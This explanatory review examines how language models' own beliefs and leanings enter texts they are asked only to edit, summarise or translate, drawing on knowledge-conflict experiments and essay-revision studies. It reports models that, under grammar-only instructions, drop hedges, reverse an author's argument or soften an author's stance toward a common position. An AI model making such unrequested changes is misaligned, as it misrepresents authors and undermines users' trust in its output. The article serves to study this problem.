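# How language models' own beliefs and values enter text they are asked only to edit, summarise or translate

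## What is a model being asked to do when it is asked only to transform a text?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, write text in reply to written requests. Many of those requests include a text to work on. A student might want the grammar in an essay corrected, an office worker might want a long report cut to a page, and a tenant might need a landlord's letter translated. Each of these is a transformation task, which is a request to change the form of a supplied text (the source text) while keeping its content. The person asking expects the facts and opinions to stay the same.

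A model asked only to transform a text often changes its meaning. It may drop a hedge, supply a reason the author left out, or shift an opinion, and across many texts such changes can run in one direction. One suspected cause is what the model has absorbed as fact and which way it leans on contested questions. To judge whether that is the cause, readers need some idea of what the common transformation tasks involve, how a model produces its words, and what would count as evidence of a model's own view rather than a slip or a habit of style.

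### How often people ask for it

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. They found that writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025 (quoted in National Review). About two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify a text the user had supplied.

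Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for office work. It classified 175,274 prompts from one week of February 2026 to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Almost a quarter of the prompts asked for edits to a text. The wider category of "content refinement" had grown from under 22% of prompts in June 2025 to 28.5% that September. It ranged by occupation from 17% in software development to 35% in marketing and 38% in real estate. Summaries look rare, at a few per cent of prompts, but the sample excludes requests made outside the chat window, such as summarising an email thread in Outlook.

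Translation was the most common single task in a set of 37,845 Australian ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) labelled 9.06% of the conversations as translation and 8.07% as editing or criticism of a supplied text. The users shared their transcripts in return for free access, so they may not be typical. Their translation conversations averaged only 1.35 turns, which suggests that most users accepted the first version. Many had little choice, since people who need a translation often cannot read one of the two languages.

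Using OpenAI's data, Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that writing's share of requests from individuals' own accounts fell by more than a third in just over two years. However, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out company accounts, so it probably undercounts work, where writing requests are more common. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a user base of more than a billion people.

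### Four tasks and one letter

Take a short letter to a neighbourhood newsletter, invented for the purpose:

> The council closed Mill Street to cars in March. My neighbour runs the bakery there, and takings is down by a tenth. The air is probably cleaner. I am inclined to think the closure was a mistake, but I would want a full year of figures before I said so to the council.

The letter has a stance, meaning a position for or against a stated proposition. Here the proposition is that the closure was a mistake, and the author leans toward agreeing without asserting it.

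Editing is the correction or polishing of a text that otherwise stays as it stands. It leaves the editor the least choice, because the default is to keep every word. The letter's only error is *takings is*, which should be *takings are*, so a request to fix only the grammar requires no other change. A request to make the letter "read better" also means deciding, at least, whether to shorten *I am inclined to think* to *I think* and whether to cut *probably*, which can look like padding. Either change would make the text tidier, but it would also make the author sound more certain than they were.

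Translation changes every word of a text, but every clause of the original needs a counterpart, so the translator has little say over what to include. Anthropic (2026) rated conversations with its model Claude from 1 to 5 for how much the model decides on its own. Translation scored among the lowest, along with arithmetic, and Anthropic describes the answer as "largely determined by the text". That description fits the content better than the wording, because the translator has to make choices that the original doesn't settle. A French version of the letter has to make the neighbour a man (*mon voisin*) or a woman (*ma voisine*), which the English doesn't specify. *A mistake* could be *une erreur*, which is fairly neutral, or *une faute*, which carries more blame. The hedge could be *j'ai tendance à penser* or the slightly more tentative *j'aurais tendance à penser*.

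Paraphrase restates a text in different words of the same language, and the writer decides how far to depart from the original. *Closed to cars* might become *banned cars from*, *pedestrianised* or *gave back to pedestrians*. All of them describe the same barrier across the same road. They differ in framing, the choice of what to stress, omit or word favourably, which can tilt a text without a false statement. The sentence about the bakery is trickier. The author puts the closure next to the fall in takings and lets the reader infer a link. *Since then takings have fallen* keeps roughly that. *As a result, takings have fallen* asserts a cause that the author never asserted. The name for this move, stating outright what the source text left for the reader to infer, is explicitation. (One could argue for placing paraphrase below translation in this order, because an unsure paraphraser can always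 keep the original word.)

Summarising means giving the main content of a text in far fewer words. It leaves the model the most choice, because the model must decide what to leave out. A one-sentence summary of the letter might be *A resident thinks closing Mill Street to cars was a mistake* or *A resident wants a year of figures before judging the Mill Street closure*. The letter supports both, but a reader would take the first as opposition and the second as neutral. An easy mistake would be to write *The closure has cost Mill Street traders a tenth of their takings*, which extends one bakery's loss to the whole street and adds a cause that isn't in the letter.

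People who ask for a transformation rarely give instructions on these points, and mostly do not notice them. When the request and the source text leave a decision open, a language model does what its training has made likely, where a human writer would rely on taste, training and opinion.

### Where a model's words come from

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next (strictly, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one). Software picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The request and the source text stand at the beginning of the stretch, so they bear on every word of the output. In symbols, the model supplies

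p(next word | request, source text, output so far).

In an ordinary chat, a model that returns the Mill Street letter with one verb corrected has generated all fifty-odd words again, because no separate step copies the parts that should stay the same. The word *probably* stays in the letter only if the source text makes it likely enough at that point.

Training sets the adjustable numbers in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing, and adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Good prediction depends on grammar, but also on facts, stock phrases and which opinions usually accompany which topics. The knowledge a model gains this way, and can state without being given a text, is called its parametric knowledge.

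In later training on preferences, people or other models compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Clear and courteous answers tend to win these comparisons. Developers may also set guidelines for sensitive subjects, so this stage can shape the model's opinions and tone as well as its usefulness.

A model's prior is what it tends to say before it takes the source text into account. In the notation above, it is p(next word | request, output so far), the same probability with the source text removed. One can observe a prior fairly directly by asking a model fifty times, in varied wording and with no letter attached, whether towns should close shopping streets to cars, and counting the answers.

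A model's "belief" here is a factual claim that it keeps making under that kind of repetition. Its "value" is a steady leaning in what it recommends, praises or avoids on a question where people disagree. An answer that changes with the phrasing of the question does not count as either. The two terms describe stable tendencies in output and imply nothing about inner conviction.

Much of a model's prior has nothing to do with belief or value. A model may favour short sentences or confident endings, and either habit could lead it to cut *I am inclined to think* from the letter even if it has no view on traffic.

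### Error, regular shift and the model's own view

A shift is any difference in meaning, emphasis or attitude between a source text and its transformed version. If the edited letter now says flatly that the closure was a mistake, that is a shift, but we can't tell what caused it from the shift alone.

A change in meaning could be a random error or a shift that recurs from text to text. Random errors vary, so a tenth becomes a third in one run, a bakery becomes a butcher's in the next, and some letters gain a hedge while others lose one. To tell the two apart, a researcher can score the stance of each source text and each output from, say, −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for), subtract the source score from the output score, and average the differences over many texts. Random error gives an average near zero with a wide spread. An average clearly above or below zero indicates directional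 bias.

There is good evidence that models change texts in consistent ways when they edit them. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) took 86 student essays about self-driving cars that the students had revised after an expert commented on them. They gave the first drafts and the same comments to three models, then converted every version into a point in a space where texts of similar meaning lie close together. The models' revisions moved the essays much further than the students' revisions did, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. They also moved them in much the same direction, which random error would not do, while the students' revisions went in various directions. But all the essays were on one topic, and movement in this space can reflect vocabulary and tone as well as opinion, so the common direction does not by itself show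 a common view.

An example from the same work shows how hard it is to infer much from a single edit. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, dropped *perhaps* and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits, but it kept the conclusion that America was not ready. An edit in favour of the technology would presumably have changed that conclusion too, so the reversed comparison looks more like a slip. Dropping *perhaps* could be a habit.

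A shift can also be regular and favour no side. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a proposition and one of five positions on it, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and had it write an argument for that position. A second call to the same model then read the argument and picked the position it seemed to express. Over 112 debate propositions, GPT-5.4 recovered the two strong positions at least 98% of the time, but plain "Agree" only 15% of the time and plain "Disagree" 14%. Liu and colleagues call a move from a moderate position to the strong one on the same side "polarisation", and it remained the largest kind of change even under their most successful remedy. On the scale from −2 to +2, polarisation of both sides averages to zero and could pass for random error. It appears only on a scale that measures how strongly a text takes its side. The percentages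 do not carry over to editing, because the model started from an assigned position and had no author's text to preserve, and because some of the loss arose when the model read the argument, not when it wrote it.

A shift toward the model's own views is a regular shift whose direction matches the model's prior on the question at issue. To find one, an experimenter needs to measure that prior with no source text present, and needs source texts from both sides. For example, if a model favours closing shopping streets to cars when asked without a source text, the experimenter can give it hedged letters both for and against the closure. The possible causes of a shift would then produce different results across the two sets of letters.

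| Cause | Hedged letters against the closure | Hedged letters for the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some firmer, some softer | Some firmer, some softer |
| Habit of cutting hedges | Firmer | Firmer |
| Habit of moving to neutral | Softer | Softer |
| Pull toward the model's view | Softer | Firmer |

An experimenter who used only letters against the closure could not tell whether the model was moving the text toward its own view or habitually making text more neutral. Even with letters on both sides, a shift toward neutral is hard to classify, because a developer may have trained the model to be even-handed on contested questions, and a consistent preference for balance is arguably a value too.

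One result from Liu and colleagues could be read as a pull toward the model's own view. On the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", arguments that GPT-5.4 wrote from the position "Agree" sometimes came back as "Disagree" or "Disagree strongly". To support that reading, the reversal would have to match the answer GPT-5.4 gives when asked directly, and recur on other propositions where its own answer is known.

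Priors on questions like these take a lot of work to measure and are sensitive to wording. Priors about plain facts are much easier to establish. An experimenter can record a model's answer and then give the model a text that contradicts it, a set-up known as a knowledge conflict.

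## When a supplied text contradicts what a model has learned, which wins, and why?

A summary should report what a text claims, even where the text is wrong. Context faithfulness is how closely a model's output follows the supplied text where that text contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers have measured it mostly by asking models questions about short passages. In some experiments models ignored the passage most of the time, and in others they followed it 99% of the time. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers wrote the passages and what they asked the models to do.

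### How a knowledge-conflict experiment works

To test whether a model follows what it has learned or a supplied text, an experimenter can ask it a question, then ask again with a passage that contradicts its first answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made their passages by swapping one name for another. In a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they replaced *Germany* with *Taiwan* and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

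M = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the passage)

Answers that matched neither source were common, but the ratio leaves them out. For example, one altered passage said that *El Pollo Loco* means "Chile" (it actually means "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird".

The main model in these tests was T5, an older language model that Longpre and colleagues trained further to answer questions. It went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on one set of questions and up to 75% when trained on another. Larger versions did so more often, with the ratio on questions like those in training rising from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest. But the preference was easy to change. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to the training data, the ratio on familiar questions fell from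 27% to 2%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the problem was the passages themselves, because changing one name leaves the rest of the text supporting the old answer. In their example, a sentence makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers Washington D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write a new passage that supported the false answer throughout.

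Xie and colleagues were also more careful about what counted as a belief. They had each model answer a question without a passage and write out the background to its answer. They then showed the model that background as if it were a passage and asked again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. This removed between 2% and 17% of cases on their main question set, depending on the model.

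Models that had kept to memory when a name was swapped mostly followed the coherent passages. When given two coherent passages that contradicted their own answer and none that supported it, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% and GPT-4 had one of 8.9%. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, which rules out newer models as the explanation. The difference probably comes from the passages' coherence. But with one passage supporting the model's own answer and one contradicting it, the ratio rose to 43% for ChatGPT and 65% for GPT-4. Even with two passages against its answer and one in favour, GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time.

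Many texts that people want edited or summarised fall between these designs. An article that is conventional except for one surprising figure is more like a passage with a swapped name, so a model may be more likely to "correct" that figure than to depart from an article that argues an unusual case throughout.

### Copying a sentence and answering from it

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicting facts the same and varied the task. They started from questions with two documented answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. An answer counted as the model's belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected the alternative. This reduces the risk of mistaking a habit of agreeing for a belief. The test left 177 questions for one small model and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

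Each question came with passages at different levels of plausibility. One passage supported the model's own answer. Another plausibly contradicted it by supporting the other documented answer. For the least plausible level, GPT-4o rewrote a passage to support something hard to believe. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one would attribute them to a dance party.

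The models then did five tasks with this material.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Copying | Extract the sentence that answers the question, word for word |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own knowledge |
| Memory only | Answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage |
| Passage and memory | Give both the passage's answer and its own |
| Two passages | Report the answers of two passages that disagree |

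All the tasks except copying were multiple-choice with four options. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The smaller models' results out of 100 on the first two tasks were as follows.

| Model | Copying: passage agrees | Copying: plausible conflict | Copying: implausible conflict | Passage only: passage agrees | Passage only: plausible conflict | Passage only: implausible conflict |
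|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 85.2 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Conflict between a passage and a model's beliefs barely affected copying. The largest drop in accuracy was under four points, and all five models copied more accurately from implausible passages than from passages that matched their beliefs. When the models had to answer questions from the passage, all five did worse if it contradicted their beliefs.

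Telling a model to use only the passage or only its memory evidently does not stop the other from affecting its answers. On the passage-only task, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Sun and colleagues describe that as the largest gap, although their full results show a gap of about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-5.2 still had the problem despite being far more capable. It also had trouble ignoring passages on the memory-only task, where its accuracy was 89% with an agreeing passage, 34% with a plausible contradiction and 72% with an implausible one.

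These gaps probably overstate how often memory overrode the passage. A model that misreads the passage can still answer correctly from memory when the two agree, but not when they conflict, so some of the lost points are ordinary reading errors. The figures for the smaller models are also unstable. When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instructions for Mistral-7B, the model did better on plausible contradictions than on agreeing passages (58% against 45% with neutral wording), the reverse of the main result.

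The contrast between copying and answering suggests that a model editing, summarising or translating a text is more likely to alter its claims when it has to reword them. A model that corrects the grammar of a letter copies most of its sentences, so if the letter dates the end of the First World War to 1920, the date will probably survive. A model that summarises the letter has to restate the claim in new words, which gives its own knowledge more chance to affect the result. However, rewording a text may be easier than the passage-only task, which asked for an answer to a question.

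### A direct test of rewording

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, came closer to testing rewording itself. They gave nine open-weight models short database entries about local Czech and Slovak matters and asked for one or a few natural sentences stating the facts. Some entries were true, some had a name or date swapped for another real one, and some used invented names. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Another model then scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched its entries.

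False entries lowered the scores very little. Texts from swapped entries scored 0.05 lower on average than texts from true ones, and for the largest models the scores were 4.92 for swapped entries and 4.94 for true ones. A less reliable scoring model put the average difference more than three times as high. Telling the models to treat every entry as authoritative made no real difference either, perhaps because there was so little to correct.

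Occasionally a model did correct the supplied text. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born.

The facts were obscure, which may explain part of this result. The best of the nine models sorted the entries into true, altered and invented only 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. A model that has learned little about a village in Slovakia can't replace a false detail with the right one. Kochelka and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at entries that the models themselves had classified as altered, and the largest models still scored 4.92 on those. But a model can classify a date as wrong without having learned the right one. One of the clear corrections concerned a famous battle, perhaps because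 the model had learned more about it.

The task was also easier than most summaries, because the input was short and the output had to include every fact in it. Rewording alone therefore seems to cause few factual corrections when a model has little to leave out, but this may not hold when it cuts a ten-page report to a paragraph.

### Famous, changeable and disputed facts

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier results disagreed because researchers had treated different situations, or "regimes", as one. The experiments tested five recent models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. Each question came with one confident sentence that gave a different answer from the recorded one.

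When a model was given only that sentence and the question, it nearly always followed the sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick was the exception, following the sentence 72% of the time for the best-known subjects.

The sentence had less influence when the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation. Claude then followed the sentence 85% of the time, GPT-5.5 84% and DeepSeek V3 only 53%. The subject's fame also mattered more, with Llama giving up its answer in 85% of cases about obscure subjects and 54% of cases about famous ones.

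An explicit instruction had the largest effect. In a further test on 100 questions, all five models followed the supplied sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

The result of this last test seems to conflict with the losses that Sun and colleagues found on their passage-only task. A likely explanation is that Jeripity Venkata's sentence gave the answer in almost the same words as the question, so the model only had to copy a name. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, and their multiple-choice options included the answer the model already believed. Jeripity Venkata also used all the questions without first checking for firm beliefs, and Claude could answer only 52% of them correctly without help.

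Most transformation tasks resemble the most favourable of these situations, because the model has one text and at least an implied instruction to follow it. But the order of a conversation may matter. If a user asks a model what it thinks of a policy, and then asks it to summarise an article that contradicts the model's answer, the situation is closer to the one where the model had already committed to an answer.

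Whether a model accepts a supplied text over what it has learned also depends on the kind of fact. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reviews work by her group at the University of Copenhagen, including an experiment that compared facts that never change, facts that change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on one's viewpoint. Passages moved the models most on facts that never change and less on the other two kinds, even though learned answers about changing facts often go out of date. A fact's changeability predicted the models' resistance better than its subject's popularity did.

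Jeripity Venkata found the opposite. A subject's popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to its database record did not. However, the questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change, so the experiment provided little evidence about changeable facts. The Copenhagen result is more relevant to values, because disputable facts are the closest these experiments come to opinions.

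Augenstein also cautions against drawing strong conclusions from tests that use constructed passages. When her group tested models on real claims and documents, conflicts were rare, and models rejected the supplied text less often than artificial tests had suggested. Models were also less faithful to long documents, which is a concern for summaries.

Some researchers who study these conflicts do not want the passage to win. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that follow false passages. They asked a model each question 32 times with no passage to see how well it knew the answer, then supplied passages with the answer altered by increasing amounts. For example, a census year of 2006 became 1966 or, at the extreme, 2106. When the model knew a fact well, it soon stopped following the passage as the error grew. When it knew a fact poorly or not at all, it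 followed the passage more than 70% of the time even when the error was extreme.

Zhou and colleagues count that as a failure because they want true answers. But a person or model translating a report that contains 2106 should keep the number, perhaps with a query to the author. Zhou and colleagues tested a remedy in which two copies of the model, only one of which could see the passage, debated whether it was reliable. With GPT-4o, this raised the share of true answers on altered passages from 42% to 55%. In editing, summarising or translating, the same change would mean that the model overrode the author more often.

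### How passage and memory combine

The passage and what the model learned in training both affect the same next-word probabilities, and by default no separate step chooses between them. Suppose a passage lists three World Cup wins for Argentina, but most of the training data date from before the third. The passage makes *three* more likely, but even a large increase can leave it less likely than *two*, which the training data favour.

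Researchers have tried to find which parts of the network determine whether an answer follows the passage or stored facts. Some of this work examines attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier words into the computation of the next one. Sun and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata both recount that Jin and colleagues identified "context heads", which mostly carry information from the passage, and "memory heads", which mostly promote stored facts. Turning off or altering selected heads could shift the answer from one source to the other. Jeripity Venkata also describes work that traces some errors to heads that fail to retain information from the passage, and others to feed-forward layers, which process each word's information between attention steps and can overwrite the passage with stored facts.

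These labels are approximate. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found that a head could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Altering one head may therefore fail to steer a model reliably, and the effects of altering several do not always add up. The location of stored facts is also uncertain. Augenstein's group removed most of the feed-forward neurons they studied without much changing a model's predictions, which suggests that these neurons hold less of the knowledge than earlier work assumed. The work on heads supports the idea that both sources are active at once, but researchers can't yet use it to predict which will prevail in a given sentence.

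### Reducing the weight of memory

Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, needs no knowledge of which component does what. Software runs the model twice for each word, once with the passage and once without, and favours the words that the passage made more likely. For a candidate word y,

p(y) ∝ p(y | passage)^(1+a) / p(y | no passage)^a

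Both runs include the request and the output so far. The sign ∝ means the results need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 applies no correction.

Take the World Cup question with invented probabilities and suppose there are only two possible answers. The passage's answer, *three*, has probability 0.40 with the passage and 0.05 without it. The answer from memory, *two*, has 0.60 and 0.95. An uncorrected model would therefore favour *two*. With a = 1 the formula gives:

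- *three*: 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20
- *two*: 0.60² / 0.95 ≈ 0.38

After rescaling, *three* has a probability of 3.20 / (3.20 + 0.38), or about 0.89. With a = 0.5 it would be about 0.70. Shi and colleagues used a = 1 for knowledge conflicts and 0.5 for summaries.

The method helped most with models that had been poor at following a passage. On passages with swapped names, LLaMA-30B improved from 9.6% to 37.7% correct. The largest FLAN-T5 model, trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original passages, it fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FLAN-T5 having seen those questions in training.

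The formula suggests a more general problem, because it boosts any answer the passage makes more likely, even if the model has misread the passage. Suppose the passage and memory agree on the right answer, which has a probability of 0.90 with the passage and 0.95 without it. A wrong name that appears in the passage rises from 0.05 to 0.10. With a = 1, the method raises the wrong name's probability further, to about 0.19.

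When a model edits the Mill Street letter, context-aware decoding would help to preserve the author's hedge, because *probably* is much more likely after *The air is* when the model can see the letter than when it can't. But the formula doesn't distinguish mistakes from deliberate wording, so it would also help to preserve *takings is*, the one error the author wanted fixed.

### What newer methods gain and lose

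Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, found that methods for making models follow a passage often replace one kind of error with another. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and gives them to a model along with a question.) Sometimes a model ignored the passage and answered from memory. At other times it used the passage but took the wrong thing from it. These were the error rates on altered questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test:

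| Method | Answered from memory | Misread the passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.4% | 7.1% | 23.5% |
| Prompting the model to follow the passage | 9.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 9.0% | 16.4% | 25.4% |

Both corrections nearly halved the errors from memory, but the total number of errors stayed about the same. Counting only reversions to memory would have made both corrections look clearly successful.

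In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model first writes down what it knows about the question. Software then finds the parts of the passage that deal with the same points. The model answers from those parts and goes back to the full passage if they seem unreliable or incomplete. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the altered SQuAD questions rose from 69.5% to 86.3%. On questions with no conflict, it rose slightly, from 95.2% to 96.6%, while context-aware decoding lowered it by 4.1 points and a role-play prompt by 13.8.

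The role-play prompt beat the method with Qwen2.5-7B on a set of questions about current events, 86.7% to 84.1%, and Augenstein's group found no overall winner in a broader comparison of techniques. The method would also need changes before it could help with editing or translation, because it uses a question to decide which facts matter, and those tasks don't come with one. Asking a model to state its own knowledge first might even backfire, because the models in Jeripity Venkata's tests followed a document much less after they had committed to an answer.

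Two simpler measures may be easier to apply because they don't require access to the inside of the model. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator thinks. It raised Llama's accuracy on the altered SQuAD questions to 73.4% without lowering it on the ordinary ones. This framing suits summaries, which can begin with "the author argues that", better than edits, which have to stay in the author's voice. Sun and colleagues got a similar benefit by repeating the passage in the prompt, which worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the passage was right.

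### Facts in answers and opinions in edits

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts in question answering. A question about a World Cup has one answer in the passage and usually a different one in the model's memory, so a researcher can see which one the model gives. If a model shortened *I am inclined to think* to *I think* in the Mill Street letter, this kind of test would miss the lost hedge, because the writer considers the closure a mistake in both versions.

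A model can also change a text's stance without contradicting anything in it, for instance by cutting the request for a full year of figures. Context-aware decoding could in principle make such changes less likely, but Shi and colleagues tested whether it kept news summaries true to their sources in wording and fact, and did not measure opinion. The Copenhagen finding on disputable facts gives some reason to expect models to resist a supplied text more where people disagree. But that finding too comes from question answering, so learning what happens to an author's opinion in an edit requires comparing opinionated texts with the versions that models return.

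## Do edits and rewrites change an author's position?

Edits and rewrites can change an author's position, and the instruction makes a large difference. When someone asks a model only to fix the grammar, the argument usually stays the same. Models more often strengthen, weaken or even reverse the author's opinion when asked to improve a text or make it more engaging, and on several contested topics these changes mostly favour the same side. Some researchers have still concluded that rewriting preserves content well, partly because they measured the overall similarity of the texts rather than the positions expressed in them.

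### Writing with a model

The research by Abdulhai and colleagues included a study of student essays about self-driving cars and a trial with 100 participants. Only the study of student essays tests what happens to a finished draft.

In the trial, native English speakers in the US wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the second group, 28 had the model generate little or none of their text, and 27 relied on it heavily. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people without a model. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as those who worked without a model.

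This is weak evidence about editing, because the heavy users had the model write much of the essay and often had no full draft for it to distort. Participants also chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. That would produce more neutral essays even if the model changed nobody's position. Lighter users wrote essays similar to those of people without a model.

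Abdulhai and colleagues also compared human-written peer reviews from a 2026 machine learning conference with reviews that detection software had classified as model-generated. This comparison has the same limitation because nobody has the reviewers' own drafts.

### Five instructions for 86 essays

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the students wrote their essays as opinion pieces for a local newspaper. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku later revised the same first drafts under five instructions.

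| Label | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay" |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and write the rest |
| Expansion | Develop the ideas in more detail and depth |

Large changes are expected in completion and expansion, which require new content. The label "minimal" is misleading, because the instruction is to rewrite the text at about the same length, which is closer to a paraphrase than a light edit. The models replaced a lot of the wording. On a measure of how much the mix of words changes, where 0 means the same words in the same proportions, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models' "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62.

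The grammar instruction is the best test of an edit that should leave the content alone. However, in the main results the models also had the expert's comments, some of which advised on improving the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out, the grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays about a third as far as with them. Without comments, the "minimal" rewrites by the same two models moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar edits did.

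### What the movement measures

These distances come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings are close together. To make them easier to compare, Abdulhai and colleagues plotted each essay as a point on a plane, using the two directions in which the essays differed most. An arrow from the first draft to the revision shows how far the essay moved and which way.

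An embedding does not separate opinion from style. Changing *takings is down by a tenth* to *revenue has declined by 10%* in the Mill Street letter would move the letter's point on the plane without changing the claim. Changing *the closure was a mistake* to *the closure was not a mistake* would reverse the letter's position, but might move the point less because it adds only one word.

Under the "minimal" instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, while the students changed the frequency of each word type by less than about 5%. Some of the movement in a common direction is therefore a change in style, toward more impersonal prose. The arrows don't show how much of it is a change of position, so it helps to read the essays.

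### What happened to the arguments

The clearest failure under the grammar instruction is the Claude Haiku edit that reversed a student's weighing of perks and cons. The edit also changed the surrounding text.

| | Student's draft | Grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a gradual transition | "would cause lingering tension" | "would cause tension and last until production costs are reduced" |
| Weighing up | "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
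| Conclusion | "perhaps America is not ready" | America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently" |

The edit also changed the ending, turning the student's doubt about the technology into a condition for introducing it. The expert's comments may have prompted the remark about production costs, but they are unlikely to have prompted the reversal.

One of several essays that Abdulhai and colleagues reproduce in full opposes self-driving cars, calling them "more of a hindrance to society than a help". The student kept that claim word for word when revising. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited the claim to "the near term" and added support for continued testing. The "minimal" edit replaced it with a remark about "serious trade-offs".

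A student who favoured self-driving cars ended an essay with the hope that traffic incidents might stop altogether. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit weakened this to a claim that the cars could "dramatically reduce traffic fatalities", and added worries about hacking and lost jobs. In their own revision, the student also changed a paragraph about cost and unfinished technology to cover possible opposition, so the expert may have asked for more on that subject.

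In another essay, a student saw benefits in self-driving cars but was wary of them and would not buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the student firmly opposed making them popular. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead supported their "continued development and careful integration". Both the student and the model changed the essay's original position. The students' revisions show how authors respond to advice on their drafts, so they are a poor standard for judging whether an edit preserves the author's position.

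Abdulhai and colleagues describe the models' revisions as moving toward support for self-driving cars. These examples suggest a slightly different shift, toward cautious and well-regulated adoption. GPT-5 mini softened both the opponent's and the enthusiast's positions, as we would expect if it tends to move text toward neutral. But a few essays chosen as illustrations aren't enough to show which description is right. Testing that would require scoring the stance of many texts on both sides, before and after the model's changes.

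### Scoring an opinion from 0 to 1

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, did this for social media posts. They used two collections of texts that people had already labelled as for or against a topic. One contains Twitter posts on six topics, and the other contains single-sentence arguments on eight. Abortion appears in both, so there are 13 topics in all.

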